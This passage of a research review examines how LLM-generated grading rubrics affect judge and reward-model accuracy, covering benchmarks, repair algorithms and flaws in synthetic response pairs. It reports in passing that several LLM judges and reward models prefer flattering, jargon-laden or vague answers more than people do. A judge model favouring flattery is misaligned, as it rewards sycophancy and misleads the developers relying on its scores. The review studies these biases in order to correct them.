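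Dixit and Hosseini then measured how much one fault, bundling, affects scores. Suppose a criterion gives six points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. A response that mentions one gets all six. If the criterion is split into three, one for each sign and worth two points each, the same response gets two. If the original criterion requires all three signs, splitting it raises the score of a response that mentions two from zero to four.

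As expected, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations, by 8.4 points out of 100 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded its own responses and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same responses. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points, also as expected. Across the whole benchmark, the net change was at most 2.9 points for any of six models, and their ranking stayed the same. On a mental health benchmark, splitting tended to raise scores because more of its "at least one" criteria were penalties.

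A change in the score doesn't prove that the original criterion was wrong. If a patient with chest pain needs to hear either "call an ambulance" or "go to the emergency department now", a response should not lose half the points for leaving one out. But when the choice between one combined criterion and two separate ones was an accident of drafting, it still affects whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

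These results also show that doctors, like models, write rubrics with faults. The study did not compare the doctors' rubrics with generated ones, so it does not show whether doctors or models make more of these faults.

### Different models write different rubrics

In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models from 2024 wrote general rubrics for four kinds of text. Each rubric had to work for a whole dataset, so the models wrote broad criteria such as coherence, five to eight each. When they were given only a description of the task, 75% to 100% of their distinct criteria for dialogue matched human ones, as did 40% to 80% of those for news summaries. Matching "coherence" is much easier than noticing a missing interest rate, which may explain why these results look far better than those in RubricBench.

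The models' rubrics emphasised different things. For dialogue, GPT-4o included depth, creativity and humour, while Llama 3.3 70B included fluency and understanding of the context. The researchers then had other models score responses with both models' rubrics. On dialogue, the scores mostly agreed, especially with Llama's rubric, where reliability was between 0.73 and 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). On summaries of biomedical papers, reliability was below 0.2 for every criterion in both rubrics. Even for "accuracy", the correlations between GPT-4o's scores and the other models' ranged from −0.15 to 0.20, so a summary's score depended largely on which model gave it.

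Even when the models used human rubrics, their scores for the biomedical summaries had a correlation of at most 0.30 with those of human experts, compared with about 0.8 for dialogue. The generated rubrics are therefore probably not the main cause of the low correlation. The models seem to have lacked the knowledge to judge biomedical text with any rubric, though newer models may have it.

Siro and colleagues' results for dialogue suggest that models do not understand their own rubrics better than human ones, although the paper concludes that they do. They had each model score the same responses with and without examples in the prompt. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.89 when the model used its own rubric and at 0.89 to 0.95 when it used the human one.

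### How good a standard is the human rubric?

RubricBench probably overstates how often generated rubrics cause errors in ordinary use, because its pairs are meant to mislead judges. Two of the seven judges did worse than chance without a rubric, which would be very unusual on typical pairs. If only one pair in ten were this hard and both kinds of rubric did equally well on the rest, a 27-point gap would shrink to less than three points. The hard cases still matter because they include the requests where a confident wrong answer can do damage.

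Another objection is that part of the 85% accuracy with human rubrics may reflect conventions shared by the people who wrote the rubrics and the people who chose the better responses. The rubric writers never saw the responses, but both groups may have similar views about when to refuse or ask a question. In the savings example, some users would prefer an answer that said "at 3%, you would have about 291,000" and offered to redo the sum at another rate. A rubric that gave credit for this answer would count as a failure in the benchmark.

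Human experts also disagree with one another about rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for business cases, which had 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6. On one case, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Scores based on generated rubrics correlated at 0.54 with human scores, close to the agreement among human graders, and the experts generally found the generated rubrics acceptable. But approving a finished rubric is easier than noticing what it lacks, so their approval doesn't rule out the omissions that RubricBench found.

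The length of a human rubric depends partly on convention. *Rubricon* reports that expert rubrics average 7.4 criteria on one benchmark and 30.5 on another, so a model that writes 20 criteria would seem to write too many for the first and too few for the second. Rubrics that closely resemble human ones also do not necessarily lead to better judgements. In *RubricRAG*, a model trained on human rubrics learned to reproduce much of their wording, but its rubrics were less useful to a judge than those of a model that had only been shown rubrics for similar questions.

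A fairer baseline for the hallucination rate would be the share of one expert's criteria that have no match in another expert's list. Two people drafted each RubricBench rubric separately before the reviewer merged them, so the drafts needed for that comparison should already exist. If half or more of one expert's criteria also had no match in the other's draft, most of the 54% to 76% hallucination rate would be ordinary disagreement about what to include.

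## When does a generated rubric make a judge worse, and what repairs it?

A judge can do worse with a rubric than without one. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, using GPT-4o as both the rubric writer and the judge. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answer to a hard question. Without a rubric, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time. With rubrics it wrote from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. With rubrics it wrote after reading eight sample responses, its accuracy was 66.8%.

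The table adds results for Llama 3.1 405B, another model from 2024, and for PPE, a dataset of about 10,200 choices people made between chatbot answers. The "repaired" rubrics come from an algorithm that Shen and colleagues propose.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
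| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Repaired, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Repaired, weights chosen by an LLM | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Repaired, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered judge accuracy by 10 to 16 points in every case. Adding sample responses when writing the rubrics helped, but the resulting rubrics beat having no rubric only for GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

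Ties may explain some of the drop to 42.9% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Under the paper's rule, a response wins only if its score is higher, so neither wins when both fully satisfy the rubric. If ties count as errors, a vague rubric could lead to accuracy below 50% without ever giving the wrong response a higher score. *RubricRAG* found that broad criteria did produce many ties, because good and bad responses both met them.

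### Why self-written rubrics helped on RubricBench

In Zhang and colleagues' study of RubricBench, by contrast, all seven judges did better with their own rubrics, though most gained only a few points. One possible reason for the difference is how the judges used the rubrics. In Shen and colleagues' test, the judge checked each criterion separately, and adding up the results gave the verdict. The RubricBench judges gave an overall verdict and sometimes departed from the rubric, so their own opinion of the responses could make up for a missing criterion.

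JudgeBench and RubricBench also use different kinds of pairs. Judging a JudgeBench pair usually depends on whether an answer is correct, and a model that cannot solve the problem will struggle to write a criterion that tests correctness. It may instead write a criterion such as "shows each step clearly", which a wrong answer can also meet. In many RubricBench pairs, length or formatting can distract the judge, so even a generic list of requirements might draw its attention back to the request.

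The gains on RubricBench are also unreliable. When *Support Vector Rubrics* repeated the comparison with five judges, average accuracy was 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with rubrics the judges wrote themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7.9 points and Qwen3.5-397B lost 6.1. GPT-4o-mini lost 4.3 points, although it had gained 6.5 in the original study. Its accuracy without a rubric was 56.1% in the newer test and 40.2% in the original, so the apparent benefit of a rubric may depend on how well researchers prompt the judge when it has no rubric.

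A generated rubric can lower a judge's score more when the judge already does well without one. On three broader benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with one it wrote itself.

### How one bad criterion spoils a vote

Shen and colleagues score each response with a weighted sum:

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K,

where each v is 1 or 0, as in the simple average, and w is the weight of that criterion. The response with the higher score wins, so the criteria in effect vote on each pair.

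A criterion's edge measures how well it votes. If it favours the better response with probability p and the worse one otherwise, its edge is

μ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

A criterion that picks the better response half the time has an edge of 0 and is no better than chance. A misaligned criterion tends to favour the worse response, so its edge is negative.

Suppose three independent criteria have equal weight. Two are right 65% of the time (an edge of 0.30), and a misaligned one is right 30% of the time (an edge of −0.40). The majority is right if both good criteria are right, or if only one of them is and the misaligned criterion happens to agree with it. The probability is

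0.65² + 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.4225 + 0.1365 = 0.559.

The three criteria together are therefore right about 56% of the time, compared with 65% for either good criterion alone. Deleting the misaligned criterion brings accuracy back to 65%, if a coin flip settles ties. Replacing it with a third good criterion raises accuracy to 72%.

Here, two criteria are correlated if they tend to lead to the same mistakes. If a rubric has one good criterion and two differently worded versions of the misaligned one, the two versions always outvote the good criterion, and accuracy falls to 30%.

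Shen and colleagues combine edge and correlation in an upper bound on the judge's error rate:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−E² / 2V).

E is the weighted sum of the edges. V is the variance of the weighted votes after removing the effect of the true answer, and it grows when criteria make the same mistakes. The bound assumes that every edge is positive. Without this assumption, a rubric that was reliably wrong would look as good as one that was reliably right, because squaring E removes its sign.

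If all K criteria have the same weight, edge μ, variance σ² and correlation ρ, the bound becomes

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−Kμ² / (2σ²[1 + (K − 1)ρ])).

Each extra criterion lowers the limit if there is no correlation. A correlation of ρ makes K criteria equivalent to only K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, 20 criteria are equivalent to 4.2 independent ones, 100 are equivalent to 4.8, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than 5.

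The bound is too loose to predict a judge's accuracy. For three independent criteria that are each right 65% of the time, it gives a maximum error rate of nearly 90%, while the actual rate is 28%. But it does show that a repair should add criteria with a positive edge, remove those with a negative one, and stop near-duplicates from counting several times.

### Decompose, filter, reweight

The repair algorithm, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), starts with eight sample responses to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model uses them to propose an initial rubric, which averages 7.4 criteria for JudgeBench. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the algorithm treats it as too broad and has the model split it. For example, "explains the solution" might become "states why the formula applies" and "checks the result against the original conditions".

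The criteria then pass through two filters. One discards any that favour a response by Llama 3 8B over one by GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better. The other uses an LLM to remove criteria that largely overlap with existing ones. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, by which point the average rubric has about 20 criteria.

The last step sets the weights. Nobody has labelled the responses, so the algorithm cannot measure each criterion's edge, but it can estimate from unlabelled responses how often criteria pass and fail together. It then sets the weights to

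w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) 1,

where Σ is the matrix of covariances between criteria and 1 is a list of ones. Suppose two criteria have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is independent of both, all with a variance of 1. The first two get a weight of 1/√1.8, or about 0.75 each, and the third gets 1. The overlapping pair therefore counts for 1.5 votes instead of 2. This is a partial correction. If all three had the same edge, the bound would be tightest with a weight of 0.56 for each of the overlapping criteria.

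With these weights, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench, 17.7 points more than without a rubric. Most of the improvement came from basing the rubrics on sample responses, since those rubrics reached 66.8% before any repair. The repair mattered more on PPE, where it raised accuracy from 64.7% to 73.7%.

The result also depended on Gemini's answers. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, and 60.3% when they came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro is stronger than GPT-4o, and on a maths question its samples may have contained the right answer, which the rubric could then require. Someone who uses the best available model as both writer and judge would have no stronger model to sample answers from.

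Small differences between versions of the algorithm mean little on JudgeBench. Scores with weights chosen by an LLM and scores with weights adjusted for correlation differed by 0.9 points, or about three pairs. But the order was the same on the much larger PPE, which makes the order more credible.

### Is the weaker model's answer always worse?

The filter for misaligned criteria works without human labels only because it assumes that the stronger model gives the better answer. This assumption is reasonable on average for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but the filter judges one criterion at a time, and some good criteria favour the weaker model. For example, one RubricBench question about savings leaves out the interest rate. If the stronger model assumed a rate and the weaker one asked for it, the filter would delete the most important criterion, "asks for the missing interest rate".

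Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend turning it off in such areas or checking criteria against several strong models. The filter can also miss bad criteria. If the stronger model tends to write longer answers, a criterion that rewards length will pass the filter.

*Rubricon*, a rubric generator from October 2026, uses a version of this test. It compares five responses by GPT-5.1 with three by Llama 3.1 8B, and removes a criterion if GPT-5.1's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points below Llama's. With so few responses, chance plays a large part. Even with an error-free grader, a good criterion that the stronger model meets in 60% of its responses and the weaker model in 40% has a 19% chance of being removed. A misaligned criterion that the stronger model meets 40% of the time and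 the weaker model 60% has a 39% chance of being kept.

Rubricon also removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. In one example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat, and the user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough. The generated rubric included "Does not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home". An answer that said almost nothing would meet this criterion, so Rubricon deleted it and several similar ones. The correlation between the generated rubric's ranking of eight models' responses and a doctors' rubric's ranking then rose from 0.42 to 0.93. But if a later model did give this dangerous reassurance, the rubric would have fewer criteria that penalise it.

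The average benefit of pruning was much smaller. Across four benchmarks, the first round of pruning raised the average correlation with expert rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408. On one of the four, a set of everyday consumer tasks, the correlation fell from 0.376 to 0.354. These figures combine the two pruning rules, so they don't show whether comparing strong and weak models helps by itself.

RRD as a whole performed much worse when other researchers tried it on RubricBench. *Support Vector Rubrics* rebuilt it from the paper's description, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and Qwen3-8B as the weaker model. Accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 55.2% with no rubric and 59.0% with the judge's own rubrics. *Rubricon* used GPT-5.1 to write the rubrics, counted only pairs with clearly different scores, and found 58.7%. These versions may differ from the original, but a likely reason for the poor results is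 that RRD draws its criteria from sample responses. If all eight samples assume an interest rate, nothing in them suggests that a good answer would ask for one.

The method also takes a lot of compute. To build rubrics for RubricBench's 1,147 pairs, the rebuilt version checked sample responses against criteria 273,232 times, or about 238 times per pair.

### A judge that can reject its rubric

Another approach is to teach the judge to ignore bad rubrics. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) first measured how much rubric quality matters. They trained Qwen3-8B to compare responses, then tested it on 300 hard pairs in which the worse response had the more attractive style. Qwen3-8B without this training wrote rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated them.

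| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% |
| Rated high by GPT-5 | 74.7% |
| Rated low by GPT-5 | 49.3% |

The average hides large effects in both directions, so a developer who compared only the first two rows might conclude that the judge ignores rubrics. The gap between good and bad rubrics may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 knew which response was better and rated rubrics partly on whether they separated the two.

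C2 trains the judge on examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, which it finds by measuring their effect. The base model first judges a pair without a rubric, and its margin is

m = log P(correct response) − log P(wrong response).

It then judges the pair again with each of 16 generated rubrics. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it makes the margin negative and smaller. Suppose the model gives the correct response a probability of 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the model still picks the correct response. OpenRubrics similarly keeps only rubrics that lead to the known preference.

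For each pair, C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric. It trains one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones and another, the judge, to assess whether a rubric is helpful before judging with it. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it discards the rubric and judges the pair again without one.

Across four benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 74.7% after ordinary training as a judge, 75.6% with its own rubrics and 78.5% with C2. The weaker Tulu 3 8B scored 55.0% after ordinary training, but only 52.8% with its own rubrics and 58.3% with C2. C2 uses about two and a half times as much computation as a single judgement. When the ordinary judge used the same amount of computation to take a majority vote, C2 still scored about two points higher on the benchmark where Kawabata and Sugawara tested this.

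C2's main advantage is that bad rubrics lower its accuracy less. When the share of high-quality rubrics fell from 90% to 10%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy dropped from 73% to 52%, while C2's dropped only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu, C2 was slightly worse than the ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good, probably because it rejected some useful ones.

Rejecting a rubric does not supply the criteria it lacks. Tulu, a weak judge, averaged 70.4% with rubrics from the much larger Qwen3-32B, 12 points more than with C2, so better rubrics helped it far more than learning to reject bad ones. Qwen3-8B did as well with C2 as with the larger model's rubrics.

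### Borrowing doctors' rubrics

*RubricRAG* tries to improve the rubric writer, Qwen3-14B, by giving it examples. For each health question, it finds 20 similar questions that already have physician-written rubrics and shows the model those rubrics. It then compares the model's new rubric with the one physicians wrote for the question.

| Measure | No examples | With similar rubrics |
|---|---|---|
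| Physicians' criteria missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria with no match | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.426 | 0.545 |

Retrieval accounts for only part of the increase in correlation. Examples from random health questions raised it from 0.426 to 0.466, and examples from similar questions raised it to 0.495. The rest of the gain came from having the model write the rubric without reasoning first.

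The rubrics written without examples also scored physicians' own answers much lower than the physicians' rubrics did, with an average of −0.035 compared with 0.366. One published example suggests a reason. In it, a woman in labour at a small rural clinic asks what to do if there are complications. Half of the generated rubric's ten criteria subtract points for good behaviour. For example, "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" subtracts five points. If the rubric is applied literally, an answer that did everything right would score zero, because it would gain 17 points and lose 17.

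This is the simplest form of misalignment, and a developer could catch it by first testing the rubric on an ideal answer. The version written with retrieved examples has only one such mistake in 12 criteria. It also has the kind of overlap the table shows, because it rewards advice to transfer the patient and separately penalises omitting it, so an answer without that advice loses points twice.

The method needs expert rubrics for similar questions, and a stronger model may benefit less. *Rubricon* added expert rubrics from other tasks to GPT-5.1's prompt, and the results did not improve. It suggests that the prompt already contained enough guidance, or that the tasks were too different. Using an LLM to remove duplicate criteria did not bring consistent gains either, because the LLM either deleted distinct criteria or left the duplicates in place.

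### Learning criteria from people's choices

*Support Vector Rubrics* does not write a new rubric for each prompt. It builds a bank of about 1,000 criteria from HelpSteer3, a collection of pairs in which people have marked the better response. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that the preferred response meets better than the other one does. A small network learns which criteria suit which prompts, and each criterion also gets a general weight. The score for a pair is

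F = Σ αᵢ(x) wᵢ zᵢ,

where αᵢ(x) is how relevant criterion i is to prompt x, wᵢ is its weight, and zᵢ is positive if the judge finds that the first response meets the criterion better and negative if the second does.

After each round of training, the method looks for pairs that the bank still gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, a model writes a plausible but worse alternative to the preferred response, and the method derives new criteria by comparing the two. The name refers to support vector machines, older classifiers whose decision boundary also depends on the hardest cases. For a new prompt, the system picks six criteria before the judge sees any response.

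The table shows results on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

| Rubric | All pairs | Chat | Science and maths | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 44.6% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Written by the judge | 59.0% | 54.7% | 64.4% | 48.8% |
| RRD, rebuilt version | 57.6% | 65.3% | 56.8% | 52.8% |
| Support Vector Rubrics | 82.8% | 81.8% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Written by people | 83.1% | 80.6% | 83.6% | 92.5% |

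The judge is almost as accurate with the learned criteria as with human rubrics. The criteria also worked with four other judges, with accuracy between 77.4% and 82.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on the weights, dropping to 64.3% when the six chosen criteria counted equally. With only the top criterion for each prompt, accuracy was still 81.5%.

One reason for caution is that some of RubricBench's pairs come from HelpSteer3, which also supplied the training data. The researchers removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test pairs, but the bank could still reflect the habits of the people who labelled both.

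The second is that the chosen criteria often seem unrelated to the question. On RubricBench, the system selected the bank's 27 science and maths criteria only twice in total. Its 33 safety criteria made up about a third of all selections, although only about 7% of the pairs concern safety. Accuracy on science and maths still rose by more than 20 points. The criteria may be picking up general patterns in people's preferences between responses, which would make them less useful for explaining a verdict.

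The learned criteria barely changed the average on the three broader benchmarks (87.2% with them, 87.0% without). They raised accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5% to 81.9%, but lowered safety accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8% on one benchmark and from 83.3% to 72.4% on another. HelpSteer3 has few examples of refusals, so the bank contained few criteria about them.

Although the learned rubrics matched human rubrics in accuracy, the two led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the RubricBench pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one case, a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, and the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten statement because none of them covered whether the response had done the task.

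### How much of the gap is left?

By late 2026, methods that do not learn from human preferences had closed little of the gap on RubricBench. *Rubricon* drafts five rubrics, picks the best, and adds and removes criteria over two rounds. It scored 59.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 59.3% for a coding agent free to build rubrics by any method. Both figures cover only the comparisons in which the two responses' scores differed clearly, which were roughly half of the total. The comparison did not include Support Vector Rubrics.

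Generated rubrics do better at ranking responses to ordinary professional and health questions, but their rankings still differ a good deal from those produced with expert rubrics. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation with the expert-rubric rankings was 0.428 for *Rubricon*'s rubrics and 0.393 for RRD's.

*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar level with a model that learns from its own rubrics. The model writes eight rubrics for a question, and a second model writes a response to satisfy each one. A rubric earns a reward if its response also scores well under the other rubrics. A narrow rubric should produce a response that scores well only under that rubric. But if all eight rubrics omit the same requirement, the reward will not reflect the omission.

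On 700 questions with expert rubrics, the largest GenRubric model's rankings had a correlation of 0.457 with the experts', compared with 0.434 for GPT-5.2. It ordered 60.9% of response pairs the same way as the expert rubrics, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5.2. For only the three best responses to each question, the correlations fell to 0.179 and 0.171. Generated rubrics are therefore much better at separating good answers from poor ones than at choosing among good ones. Part of the remaining gap may come from disagreement among experts, which neither study measured.

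*Rubricon* recommends that experts review and improve every generated rubric. A reviewer could write down the two or three things a good answer must do before reading the generated list. Even a short list can be worth the effort, since in Zhang and colleagues' study two human criteria helped Gemini 3 Flash more than its own full rubric did.

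## What errors do synthetic contrastive responses introduce?

*Support Vector Rubrics* and C2 both learn from pairs of responses in which one should be better than the other. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a model write one or both responses, and sometimes also decide which is better. A mistake in the pair can then end up in a rubric or in a judge's training.

### What the pairs are for

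Many systems derive criteria from pairs of responses. The OpenRubrics prompt by Liu and colleagues tells the model to list the explicit demands of the request, such as a word limit, then note each specific reason why the chosen response beats the rejected one, and finally turn each reason into a general principle. The prompt forbids any criterion that mentions a particular fact, name or number. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a step before the rubric, in which a model assesses each response on whichever dimensions suit the request, such as logic or safety, and must quote the passage behind each judgement. The model then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the two assessments.

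*QUBRIC* compares a response from a strong teacher model with one from the weaker model being trained. Its criteria are meant to be as concrete as possible, unlike those in OpenRubrics. A criterion might require the response to say that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check without knowing any physics. All three methods rely on the advantage that Shen and colleagues found in rubrics written from sample responses.

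Pairs can also help compare candidate rubrics. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues test a new criterion by having a model write one response that meets it and one that doesn't. If a judge prefers the response that meets it, that counts in favour of the criterion.

The other main use is to train judges and reward models. *Self-Taught Evaluators*, a 2024 paper from Meta, showed how to do this without human labels. In its method, a model produces the worse answer by answering a similar but different question. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, the model might write a question about a cotton shirt and answer that one well. It might recommend a hot wash, which is good for cotton but bad for wool, so this becomes the worse answer to the original question. The model then compares it with a direct answer to the original question several times, and is trained only on the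 reasoning that led to the intended verdict.

### How a pair can mislead

The answer labelled as worse may be just as good as the other. For example, the original question might ask about a cotton shirt and the changed question about a wool rug. If the same advice applies to both, the pair still labels one answer as worse, and a judge trained on it learns from a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

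Labels can also be wrong when a model chooses the preferred response. For its science and medical questions, OpenRubrics used small open models to write the responses and two reward models to rank them, then paired the best with the worst. The paper calls the labels human when it describes its quality filter, but no person had compared those responses.

Whether a hallucination in the chosen response becomes a required criterion depends partly on how the method words its criteria. Suppose a tenant asks how long her landlord has to fix a leak. The chosen response gives a deadline of 21 days under a "Repairs Code" that doesn't exist, and the rejected response says that the deadline depends on how serious the leak is. QUBRIC's approach could produce the criterion "States that the deadline is 21 days", which every accurate answer would fail. OpenRubrics would have to generalise it, perhaps to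 "Cites the specific legal rule". This is a better criterion, but an answer could still meet it by inventing a rule. CDRRM's requirement for quotations would not help, because the false deadline can be quoted from the chosen response.

Concrete criteria also make judges more consistent. In *QUBRIC*, four judge models agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 more often on concrete criteria (average kappa 0.72) than on criteria that required outside knowledge (0.61), although the second group had only 59 criteria. If a concrete criterion is false, the judges will therefore probably all make the same mistake.

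The paper also describes rubrics that failed because of how the question was rewritten. A model that had to narrow a vague question about safe testosterone levels rewrote it to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The resulting rubric required the figure 916 ng/dL and an explicit reference to the guideline. All four sampled responses failed both criteria, and none of the rubric's six criteria distinguished between them. QUBRIC avoids this by basing the rewritten question on points from several teacher models' answers. With its rewrite of the same question, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the responses.

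Another fault is a give-away cue, a superficial feature that shows which response is labelled better. *RubricRAG* paired people's answers to health questions with worse answers written by a model. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) found that models' answers to general questions were about three times as long as people's. If the same is true of health answers and nobody matches the lengths, a judge could do well on such pairs by always choosing the shorter answer.

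Schaffelder and Gatt also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other small models' answers and 7.04 on people's. Even when the answers are matched for length, a judge could therefore learn to recognise human writing instead of good advice.

Finally, a pipeline may keep unsafe text as a good example. Suppose a user asks for two cleaning tips and the model gives three, including mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas. A pipeline that reuses failed answers might write a new request for three tips and label the dangerous answer as the better response to it.

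### Lists, jargon and vague answers

Researchers can also use synthetic pairs to find out which superficial features a judge already prefers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features with 100 questions each: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with the original answer would have mixed the effect of the feature with other effects of rewriting.

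Three people also judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the standard. On average, four reward models disagreed with it on 39.4% of pairs. They disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness, which they preferred much more strongly than people did. The models' strong preference for lists was not much of an error on these questions. They preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but so did most people, and the reward models disagreed with the majority verdict on only about 13% of those pairs.

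Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. The reward models chose flattery slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. A high disagreement rate does not by itself show that a model favours a feature, because two judges who each chose the flattering answer half the time, independently, would disagree on 50% of pairs.

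The reward models may have learned some of these preferences from small imbalances in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the synthetic pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept that response labelled as rejected. The table shows how training on these pairs changed the reward models' disagreement with people.

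| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |
| Average | −6.9 |

Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The added pairs worked well for features that the models had preferred more than people did, but slightly worsened results for lists and flattery, which the models had preferred no more than people did. Every new pair had the feature in the rejected response, so the feature itself became a cue that a response was worse. Adding pairs in which the better response suits a list, such as a recipe, might prevent this, but the study did not test it.

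### When the writer and the judge are related

A judge may also favour the style of a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) describes three such relationships between the judge and the model that generates training data. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other through training, or they can belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT. A model trained on the generated data picks up the generator's style, and a related judge may then score its answers higher than they deserve.

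In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between the students. For students i and j, the preference leakage score is

PLS = ½ [(Wᵢᵢ − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (Wⱼⱼ − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ],

where Wᵢᵢ is student i's win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and Aᵢ is its average win rate from the two teachers. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%. The table gives the average over two benchmarks.

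| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but both large effects involve Gemini. The score also cannot show which of two judges is biased. In a contest without ties, one student's win is the other's loss, so the gap between the judges is the same size for both students. The score would therefore be the same whether only GPT-4o or only Gemini were biased. It uses no human verdicts, so it measures how far the judges disagree in favour of their own students, not how often they are wrong.

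The student models in this experiment learned from ordinary answers, but the same problem could affect contrastive pairs. If one model writes all the good answers and another writes all the bad ones, a judge related to the first may appear accurate because it favours that model's style. Mixing the sources might help. Schaffelder and Gatt trained Llama models on answers from people, from several models or from Llama alone, then tested how much the trained models favoured their own text as judges. Training reduced this preference most with human answers and least with answers from a single model.

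### Checking a rubric against its label

Developers often use a label-consistency filter to remove rubrics that don't fit the pair they came from. In OpenRubrics, it works as follows:

1. A model reads two responses, with a label for the better one, and writes a rubric.
2. A judge receives the responses and the rubric, but not the label.
3. If the judge picks the response labelled better, the rubric stays in the dataset. Otherwise it goes.

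*CDRRM* uses the same check to remove rubrics that are too vague to guide the judge or that lead it to the wrong judgement. *OpenRubrics* describes the rubric writer and the judge as one model, but its settings list GPT-4.1-mini as the writer and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Using two models from different companies would make the check somewhat more independent.

When a prompt has more than two ranked responses, OpenRubrics is more lenient. A rubric passes if the judge gets at least half of the comparisons right, and the filter removes only the comparisons the judge got wrong. Four responses make six comparisons. If each verdict were an independent coin flip, the judge would get at least three right 66% of the time, so a useless rubric would usually pass and be kept for some comparisons.

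The more basic problem is that the filter is circular, because the writer knows the label and looks for reasons to justify it. If the label is wrong because the labeller was impressed by a neat list, the writer may produce the criterion "Organises the steps in a numbered list". The judge then picks the response with the list, which matches the wrong label, so the rubric passes the filter.

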